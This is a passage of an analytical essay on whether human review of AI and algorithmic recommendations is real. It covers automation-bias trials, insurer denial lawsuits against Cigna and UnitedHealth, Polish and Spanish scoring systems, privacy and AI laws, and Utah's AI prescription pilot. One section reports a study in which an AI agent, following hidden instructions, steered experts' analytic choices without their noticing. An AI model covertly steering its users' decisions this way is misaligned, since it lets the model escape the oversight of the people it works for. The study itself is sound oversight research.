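In Aghion and Tirole's model, adding a second reviewer can reduce the total amount of review. When several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each has less incentive to check, and each can rely on the others. In the earlier example, where the adviser is informed half the time, a single superior is informed 55% of the time. If two superiors each get half of the benefit, each is informed only about 22% of the time, and the chance that at least one of them is informed is about 38%.

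Two doctors who sign the same recommendation can each assume that the other read it. But two reviewers will find more than one would if each can easily do a little checking and finds it very hard to do more. Reviewers are also useful together when they look for different things, as when a pharmacist checks for drug interactions and a nurse checks the patient's kidney results.

### When small departures become normal

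Whole organizations, like individual reviewers, can stop noticing risks. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which killed seven astronauts in 1986 after a seal in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had found damage to such seals after earlier flights. Each time, they studied it and judged the risk acceptable, and the next shuttle came back safely. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning sign.

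Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that the engineers and managers had mostly followed the rules and believed the risk was acceptable. They also approved it openly in formal reviews before flights, so this was not drift in the strict sense. The reviews did not protect them because the standard for approval had changed.

The same thing could happen in a hospital. A doctor skips the kidney check on a busy night and nothing goes wrong. A month later she skips it on most nights, and a new colleague learns the job by watching her. They both compare this week with last week, when all went well, rather than with the procedure the hospital first approved.

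Reviewers' standards can change even when the thing they review stays the same. In Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, 57 researchers rated research ideas in two waves, and their ratings of one unchanged idea rose by 0.61 points. The experiment didn't concern safety, and a change in rating isn't necessarily a mistake, but the shift is a reason to write a standard down instead of relying on reviewers to remember it.

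Scott Snook, an army officer who studied organizations, examined a different kind of failure in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The crew of a radar plane controlling aircraft in the area didn't intervene. Over about three years, the units involved had adapted the written procedures to suit their own work. Snook called this slow departure of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

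Each unit's changes made sense to that unit and caused no trouble while it worked alone. But each unit still expected the others to follow the written rules, and those expectations were wrong when the units suddenly had to depend on one another.

The review of software recommendations in a hospital has a similar weak point. A doctor may stop reading the recommendations because a pharmacist checks every dose. The pharmacist checks that the dose is within the normal range and assumes that a doctor has judged whether the patient needs the drug. The software company may have tested its product assuming that a clinician reads every recommendation. Each of them could describe their own practice accurately, but none would see that no one now decides whether the patient needs the drug.

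Vaughan and Snook started from a disaster and worked backwards, so their books can't show how often organizations depart from their procedures without harm. Some departures are improvements. The emergency nurses who gave aspirin before a doctor's order also departed from the formal rule, and regulators eventually changed their guidance to allow it.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can test part of this account by deliberately giving people wrong advice. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

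*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

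Doctors with the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation because they include three cases in which both groups received the same advice. If the whole difference came from the other three cases, the share of correct first choices in them fell by about 29 points. About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

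The doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, so a shortage of time can't easily explain the result. How much of the drop was automation bias is less clear, because no group worked without AI. Some doctors may have done worse because they lost the benefit of correct advice, not because wrong advice misled them. The study also had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but it wasn't enough to let these doctors reject the errors reliably.

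Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested a more routine task. Twenty primary care doctors answered patients' messages in a simulation, with replies drafted by AI. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the doctors sent 35% to 45% of these unchanged.

This task combined several of the pressures described above, since most of the drafts were fine and each needed only a click to send. A doctor who sent a draft unedited may still have read it and missed the error. A doctor who corrected the greeting but left the error in place would count as having edited the draft. The study was small and used no real patients, so the exact percentages matter less than the finding that doctors often sent faulty drafts unedited.

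The third experiment produced a more striking number, though it measured something else. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin describe it in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. With help from an AI agent, each specialist analysed whether an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative had worked, and recommended expanding or ending it.

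The analysts faced four technical choices, each with two defensible options. One choice, as Turner (2026) explains in *AI advice and expert judgment*, was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

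The analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they explained their choices afterwards, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

A separate coin flip set the agent's preference on the final recommendation. This preference had a much smaller effect, 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the agent's randomly assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Much of the agent's influence on the conclusion therefore seems to have come through the earlier technical choices, where a manager who reviewed only the conclusion could easily miss it.

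Pistillo and colleagues cite the 86% figure as a reason to doubt that human authorization guarantees a human decision. The figure supports that doubt well, but it doesn't show that experts accept bad advice, since neither option was wrong. An analyst who sees little difference between two reasonable methods loses little by taking the agent's suggestion.

The analysts may even have been right to rely on the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, says that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with AI. The danger is greater when many teams use the same model. If it favours one method, the teams' agreement may look like independent confirmation when it only reflects the model's preference.

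The study's researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, and the company that makes the agent published the results. But an effect this large is unlikely to have come from flexible analysis alone.

Experience doesn't seem to protect reviewers much. In the same study, research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that helps detect cancer. The six most skilled readers found fewer of the difficult cancers with the software. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result fits the theory, because the best readers have the most independent judgment to lose.

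### Judging before seeing the advice

An obvious remedy is to make reviewers form an opinion before they see the AI's advice. They then have to look at the case, and they have their own opinion to compare with the advice. In Aghion and Tirole's model, this raises E by making the superior investigate first.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) report a randomized trial with 70 clinicians that compared giving an AI system's diagnosis before and after the clinician's own assessment. The AI then summarized where the two agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that was not statistically significant. They scored 75% when they used conventional resources.

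This is disappointing for the remedy, but the trial wasn't a hard test of it. The AI scored 90% on its own, so following it was usually right. Judging first should matter most when the advice is wrong, and overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance in those cases.

In the farming study, analysts who had already taken a side when the agent gave its view were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent disagreed with them than if it agreed. So people can quickly abandon an opinion they formed beforehand, at least when both options are defensible and the agent argues well. Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest that agents should ask for the user's view first or present the strongest case for both sides, but their trial didn't test either idea.

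When the doctor has to judge first, the software also saves her little time, because she must work out every dose herself. She may start to enter a quick guess just to unlock the recommendation. Judging first makes more sense for a small sample of cases, or for the patients for whom the software is most often wrong.

It may be better to make checking easier. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people rely less on wrong answers when they made an answer much easier to check than to work out from scratch. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more by being right. We would expect both results if reviewers weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. However, a diagnosis usually can't be verified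 as easily as a maze solution, which anyone can check by tracing the path.

A potassium dose might be quicker to check if the doctor saw the last three results, the kidney function and any new drugs next to it. If that cut the checking time from three minutes to 20 seconds, the cost would fall from $12 to about $1.30. Checking would then be worthwhile even at an error rate of 1%, if the doctor still caught half of the errors. A long written justification could make checking less worthwhile, since it takes time to read and may persuade her without giving her anything to verify.

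### Why a high acceptance rate proves nothing

Hospitals can easily count how often doctors accept recommendations, but that number alone is nearly useless for telling whether doctors review them, because doctors should accept good advice. If software is right 99% of the time, a perfect reviewer accepts 99% of its recommendations, and a reviewer who never reads them accepts 100%.

Even a large shift in authority may barely change the acceptance rate. In one version of Aghion and Tirole's model, an informed superior agrees with the adviser's proposal with probability α. If α is 0.9, a superior who is informed 80% of the time accepts 92% of proposals, and one who is informed 10% of the time accepts 99%. Between these two cases, the adviser's share of real decisions rises from 18% to 81%, as in the first example. A manager who watched the acceptance rate would see it rise seven points and might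 attribute the change to better software.

It is more useful to ask how often reviewers accept wrong advice. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and compare three doctors:

| Doctor | Correct advice accepted (of 950) | Wrong advice accepted (of 50) | Overall acceptance | Share of wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 950 | 10 | 96% | 20% |
| Rejects 4% at random | 912 | 48 | 96% | 96% |
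| Never reads | 950 | 50 | 100% | 100% |

The first two doctors in the table have the same acceptance rate, but only one of them protects patients. The table also shows why a hospital shouldn't set a target for overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation). A doctor could meet the target by rejecting recommendations at random, which would mean rejecting 38 correct ones and only two wrong ones.

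A hospital needs both columns, because a doctor who rejects all advice accepts no wrong advice but is useless as a reviewer. The team at LDS Hospital could report both for its ventilator program because it could judge each instruction against its paper flow diagrams. Most hospitals have no comparable standard for AI advice, so someone would have to review a sample of cases independently to find out which recommendations were wrong.

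It is harder to tell whether a doctor is reviewing recommendations carefully when the software is good. If 1% of recommendations are wrong, a doctor who handles 200 will see about two errors. If she accepts both, she may be careless or just unlucky. To get more evidence, the hospital can pool the figures for many doctors, wait much longer, or plant errors, as Pistillo and colleagues propose for staff who approve AI agents' decisions.

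Overrides can also fall for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. Aghion and Tirole warn that human advisers stop proposing what they expect the superior to reject. The same could happen with software if its developers adjusted it to produce whatever advice doctors accept most readily. Overrides would then fall even if the advice were no more accurate.

When no answer is clearly wrong, nobody can count how often reviewers accept wrong advice. An organization could instead copy the farming study and randomly vary which of two defensible options the software suggests. If the staff's choices change with the suggestion, the software is making those choices, even if staff sign off on them.

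## How insurers and public offices let scores decide, and how the law responded

A hospital gains little when its doctors stop reading recommendations, but a health insurer can gain a lot from skipping review because it pays doctors to read claims and may then have to pay the claims too. Two large American insurers are being sued over how their staff used a computer's output. In Poland and Spain, officials with no such financial motive also left nearly all scores unchanged.

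### Denials signed in batches

In many American states, an insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna handled these reviews for tests and treatments that typically cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna kept a list called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", of the conditions for which it would pay for each test. A computer compared claims with the list and flagged the mismatches. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50 at a time.

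Company documents showed more than 300,000 claim denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at the average speed.

The system made small claims worth denying. An ordinary denial, in which a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PxDx, said it had been cheaper to pay small claims than to review them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. The company would probably have lost money on those denials if it had fully reviewed each claim.

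Cigna's process never required doctors to open a file, so the lack of review was built in from the start rather than a habit that developed gradually. A former official who helped conceive the program said that his team thought it might be in a legal grey zone and that Cigna's lawyers approved it.

Patients could appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% to do so. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed the denial of a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though documenting one would have been difficult without a test. An outside reviewer sided with van Terheyden seven months after the test. Appeals are a form of retrospective review, but they correct mistakes only for patients persistent enough to file one.

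Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment and so denied nobody care. The last point is true, but the patient still gets the bill. In court, Cigna called the reporting "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That hardly matters here, since an insurer can settle a claim as completely with a simple list as with a complex model.

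Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. A federal judge let part of the case go ahead in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits because the patients hadn't identified specific plan terms that entitled them to payment (Thomson Reuters, *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed*). Some plaintiffs could still pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duty to act in their interests and competed unfairly. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), these claims survived because Cigna's terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care.

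The case is moving slowly. On August 12, 2026, the parties agreed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to dismiss one plaintiff, leaving two. They reported in another *Joint Stipulation* (2026), dated August 24, that Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and that they were coordinating witness interviews with a similar suit in Connecticut. No court had yet ruled on whether a signature that takes 1.2 seconds counts as a doctor's evaluation.

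### A target for nursing home stays

UnitedHealth Group, the largest American health insurer, gave its doctors a larger role. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that provide Medicare benefits. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient with similar people in a database of six million.

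The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces an investigation of this software by Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the news site STAT. They obtained internal documents that set targets for naviHealth's case managers, the nurses and therapists who follow patients during their stay. In 2022, case managers had to keep stays within 3% of the length nH Predict projected. In 2023, naviHealth cut the margin to less than 1%.

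The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. If the software allotted ten patients 100 days, they could stay no more than 101 days in total. If one of them caught pneumonia and needed five extra days, the other nine had to stay at least four fewer days in total than the software had allotted them. A case manager who disagreed with the software about one patient therefore used up the margin for the others.

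Former case managers told Ross and Herman that supervisors cared intensely about this number. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing her goals, including this one, and for filing documents late. The patients' *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that naviHealth disciplined and fired employees who departed from the projections. A company spokesperson replied that the target was one of several performance measures and that nobody applied it to an individual patient's care.

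UnitedHealth also denies that the software made any coverage decision. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that case managers may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether Medicare covers a longer stay, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews it individually without relying on nH Predict. The roughly 2,000 case managers use the software to plan for discharge and to help set the dates when they check whether a patient still qualifies.

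Both accounts could be largely true. A doctor might judge every referred case on its merits, while the projected date influences when a case comes up for review and the target influences what the case manager recommends. The AI agent in the farming experiment also had much of its influence through earlier technical choices. Finding out who really decided would require comparing similar patients with different projections, and nobody has published such a comparison.

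At least one record conflicts with the company's account. In 2019, nH Predict estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. A naviHealth doctor cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still couldn't dress herself. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". But the record shows only one doctor's reasoning, from a year before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth.

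According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a Senate investigation confirmed that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealthcare adopted both at about the same time, so we can't tell whether the increase came from the nH Predict software or from naviHealth managing care more strictly.

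Critics often say that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, traces the figure to the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed won about 90% of the time but that only about 0.2% appealed. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The error rate among the other 99,800 could be nearly as high, or it could be much lower, since patients with the strongest cases are more likely to appeal. The 90% figure is good evidence that some denials were wrong, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many.

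The families of two patients sued in November 2023. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the breach of contract claims, which depend on whether UnitedHealthcare honoured its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on whether it had designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on how it paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and on what its internal AI review board did. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code. Putting the documents first seems right, because the code can't show whether a therapist was afraid to ask for three more days.

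In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members and said the case should be ready for trial by December 6, 2027. *Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), issued on September 1, extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and required both sides to propose new dates for other steps, so a trial could come later.

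### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

California responded to reports like these with SB 1120, a law in force since January 2025. Under it, only a licensed doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, not software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The clinician must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Insurers may still use software in the process, but it may not rely solely on data about groups of patients.

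A PxDx denial as ProPublica described it would fail this test, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file can't have considered the patient's history. But the law sets no minimum time, so a doctor who denied a claim after spending 40 seconds on a good summary of the file could meet every condition. Timing records are still useful to a regulator, because an average of 1.2 seconds is too short for doctors to have read the files, although an average of 60 seconds wouldn't prove that they had.

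The law lets software approve care but restricts denials. This makes sense, since a mistaken approval costs the insurer money, while a mistaken denial can harm the patient. The rule also keeps the number of cases that need a doctor fairly small, which should give doctors more time for each.

Other states have passed similar laws with different wording. Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. A doctor who reads the file quickly and agrees with the software could comply. Texas goes further and bans automated systems from making such a denial, even in part. An insurer there might therefore have to show that the software's output didn't influence the doctor, which would be difficult if the doctor saw the output before reading the file.

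Many patients also fall outside these laws. States generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves, and federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, the main market for nH Predict. Medicare has its own rule, which CMS explained in a 2024 memo quoted by Blumenthal (2025), a senator who had led the investigation of these insurers. Software may assist a coverage decision, but a plan breaks the rules if it bases the decision on a larger data set "instead of the individual patient's medical history". CMS proposed further restrictions on insurers' use of AI in December 2024 but left them out of the final rule in April 2025.

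The federal rule would prohibit a denial based only on nH Predict's projection, but it does not clearly address staff targets. A case manager can read the whole history, believe the patient needs another week, and still recommend a denial to keep her job.

### Clerks and police officers who rarely disagreed

In 2014 Poland's job centres began sorting unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers, and a computer calculated the profile, which determined what help the person could get. About a third of people fell into the third profile, which in practice excluded them from most training and job placements.

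Clerks could change the computer's result, so officially it was only advice. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases. They had to explain a change but not an acceptance, even if the profile cut someone off from training. They also had little time for each person and worried about what their supervisors would say, and some thought the computer was more objective than they were.

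The figure may understate the clerks' influence, since a clerk who thought a profile was unfair could have recorded a vague answer differently to get another profile without formally changing it. But she would have had to guess how profiles were calculated, because the government did not publish the method.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the government needed a statute, not just a ministry regulation, to decide what data it could collect for profiling. The ruling led the government to abolish profiling the following year. The judges did not have to consider whether the clerks were really making the decisions, so a ministry with a properly drafted statute could have kept the same software and the same rushed interviews.

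Spain's VioGén system has lasted much longer. Since 2007, police have used it when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. They fill in a questionnaire, and the software calculates the risk of another attack. The risk level determines how the police protect her, from occasional phone calls to a permanent guard.

The Eticas Foundation reported in a 2022 outside audit that officers kept the calculated level in about 95% of cases. Eticas had no access to the system and relied on public documents and interviews. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so the 95% includes any cases in which they thought the level was too high. An officer who raised a level had to justify the change and commit a station that might be understaffed to more work. Keeping the calculated level avoided both problems, at least until something went wrong.

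The *New York Times* reported in 2024 on Lobna Hemid, whose husband killed her weeks after VioGén rated her as low risk. It also cited a review of 98 killings in which 55 of the women had been rated negligible or low risk. These deaths are a serious warning, but the review doesn't show that the software performs worse than officers would alone. Most women who report violence get one of the lower ratings, so even a good system would miss some killings, and nobody knows how many of the 55 women an unaided officer would have recognized as being in danger.

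Spain kept the system but revised it. The new version, in use since January 2025, removed the lowest level, "no appreciable risk." Every woman in the system is now rated at least low risk and receives the protection that comes with that rating. This makes the default safer without relying on an officer to disagree with the system's rating.

### What counts as a human decision

Privacy laws give people extra rights when a machine alone decides something important about them, so organizations have a reason to say that a person was involved. Two hypothetical officials help to compare the legal tests. The first spends 20 seconds on an application. She is trained in what the score means, sees the main facts of the case beside it, and may reject the score. The second clicks "approve" without looking.

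#### The EU Court and SCHUFA

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. In case C-634/21, a German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA gave her a general explanation and argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to lend.

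The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in December 2023, ruling that a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, nobody could be made to explain the score, because the lender usually can't explain it and the company that can would be exempt.

A person relying on this ruling has to show that a computer produced the score, that the effect was significant, and that the outcome largely depended on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

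The official's 20 seconds don't necessarily help here. She may read every file carefully and agree with the score 98% of the time because it is usually right, but an observer could still conclude that her office draws strongly on it. The test seems to measure how much authority the score has in practice. A high rate of agreement is relevant evidence of that, though it proves little about whether anyone is reviewing. The Court didn't say how strong the influence must be, so it is unclear when careful agreement becomes dependence.

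A score that fails the test is still lawful if a contract requires the automated decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents to it. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

#### The United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act doesn't say what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can add detail through regulations.

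The careful official would probably pass. European regulators' earlier guidance on Article 22, which influenced British practice, said that review must be more than a token gesture and must be done by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Her colleague has the authority but didn't use it, so he should fail. Their approvals are identical, so the office would have to keep other evidence to show which of them had reviewed the case properly.

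The consequences are milder than before. British organizations may now automate most decisions if they inform people and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data. An employer that passes the test need not offer these safeguards, so it has an incentive to describe a weak review as meaningful.

#### California

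California's privacy regulator has written the most precise definition. Its rules on automated decisions cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, employment and health care. To show human involvement, a business must have a person who:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information; and
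- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The 20-second approval passes if the official actually considered the other information. Clicking to approve without reading fails the second condition, however well trained the person is. A Polish clerk might have met the first and third conditions on paper, but an investigator would have had to ask what she analysed in the time available.

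Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply. If no person is sufficiently involved in a decision, the business must notify people beforehand, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The state's privacy law exempts much of the medical information that hospitals and insurers hold, so these rules will rarely apply to a dose of potassium or a denied claim.

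#### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mainly requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The organization that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

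Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it. It will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, public benefits and policing, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The list of high-risk uses includes police tools that assess someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime, which seems to cover VioGén.

The careful official clearly causes no breach of the Act, and her colleague might not either. A maker can comply by supplying clear explanations and a working button to reject the output, even if a user never presses it. The colleague's employer would be more likely to be in breach if it had given him 400 cases a day, because it must provide support as well as authority. The Act is stricter about identifying people from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must each confirm the match before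 anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

#### The FDA

The FDA's condition that clinicians be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation also concerns the software's design. A maker can meet it by explaining in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in tests.

A doctor who takes 20 seconds to check a potassium dose, with the kidney results on the screen, is using the software as the FDA intends. Approving the dose unread departs from that intended use but doesn't by itself make the software a regulated device.

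The January 2026 revision also relaxed one restriction. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA expected unregulated software to offer a clinician several options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This spares doctors from lists padded with bad alternatives, but it also means they can accept the recommendation without comparing it with any other option.

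None of these tests requires an organization to report how often its reviewers accept wrong advice. A company can usually produce a job description and a training course much more easily than evidence that its staff catch mistakes.

### Whether requiring a human helps

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that rules of this kind can do harm. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the rules require, for reasons like those that make doctors defer to software. Yet the rules let an agency adopt a weak system on the grounds that an official will correct its mistakes. If she misses one, she may be blamed for it, even though the agency and the software's maker were better placed to prevent it.

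Green's argument fits Poland well. Whenever someone criticized the calculation, the ministry could point out that clerks had the right to change a profile, though they almost never did. An insurer could do the same if it met SB 1120 by adding a doctor at the end of an unchanged process.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that software handles unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so they add a person to the process. But a person who sees hundreds of routine cases an hour may no longer notice the unusual ones. The combination can have faults that neither the person nor the software has alone.

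Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state what the person involved in a decision is for, since someone who corrects errors needs different conditions from someone who gives applicants a human being to talk to. They don't argue for or against involving a person. They also want the law to regulate the whole arrangement, including the staff's working conditions, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors. For naviHealth, this might mean banning length-of-stay targets for anyone who makes coverage recommendations, which could protect patients more than a second doctor's signature would.

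There is still a good case for keeping the requirement. Reviewers catch mistakes under the right conditions, as the staff at LDS Hospital did with the ventilator program. A promise of human judgment also gives patients something to enforce. The remaining claims against both insurers rest largely on the insurers' own statements that doctors or clinical staff would decide. If the insurers had openly said that software would decide, those patients might have had no claims left.

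Human review can also protect people by being expensive. Before PxDx, Cigna paid many small claims because having a doctor deny them cost too much. Crootof and colleagues include such "friction" among the roles a person can play. This safeguard is crude because it also protects unjustified claims and raises the cost of insurance for everyone. But an insurer that can deny a claim for almost nothing has less reason to care whether each denial is right, especially if it expects only one patient in 20 to appeal.

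Green would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm before adopting it and to present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then examine the proposal and reject it. Lawmakers could combine this with a law like SB 1120 by keeping the doctor and also requiring the insurer to test how many deliberately wrong denials its doctors catch.

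## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah has openly given an AI system permission to renew prescriptions, whereas Cigna and UnitedHealth insist that people decide their claims. A published contract states which drugs the system may renew and when the permission ends. Officials with the power to approve the change signed the contract, so the change wasn't drift.

The system belongs to Doctronic, a company that runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a state agency created in 2024, can relax a rule for one company for a limited time to learn whether the rule still makes sense. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets out the terms. The office, the company and the state's licensing division had all signed it by October 24, 2025, although its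 title calls it a draft. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), calling it the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals.

### What the agreement allows

The agreement resembles a standing order in which software takes the nurse's place. If a patient meets the conditions, the software may authorize a pharmacist to supply another 30, 60 or 90 days of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and patients may get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician.

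An attached list names 192 drugs, including statins for cholesterol, blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and contraceptives. It leaves out injections and controlled substances (drugs the law restricts because people may misuse them). The list omits potassium supplements but includes furosemide, which can lower a patient's potassium, and spironolactone, which can raise it. It also includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, which can cause serious bleeding.

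A patient goes through five steps:

1. **Identity.** An outside company verifies who the patient is, which also makes it hard for one person to collect the same drug through several accounts.
2. **Prescription.** The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. **Pharmacy records.** The software looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician licensed in Utah.
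4. **Clinical questions.** The software asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms and new illnesses. It also asks whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests.
5. **Decision.** The software applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

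The main weakness of this procedure is its heavy reliance on information from the patient. Suppose a man asks for another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. If his bottle shows 10 milligrams and the pharmacy record shows 20, the software will detect the mismatch. If he reports fainting, it should refer him to a doctor. But if his kidneys have begun to fail and he doesn't know it, his answers won't reveal the problem. A nurse replacing potassium, by contrast, has a recent blood result and can see the patient.

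### How doctors' review is meant to shrink

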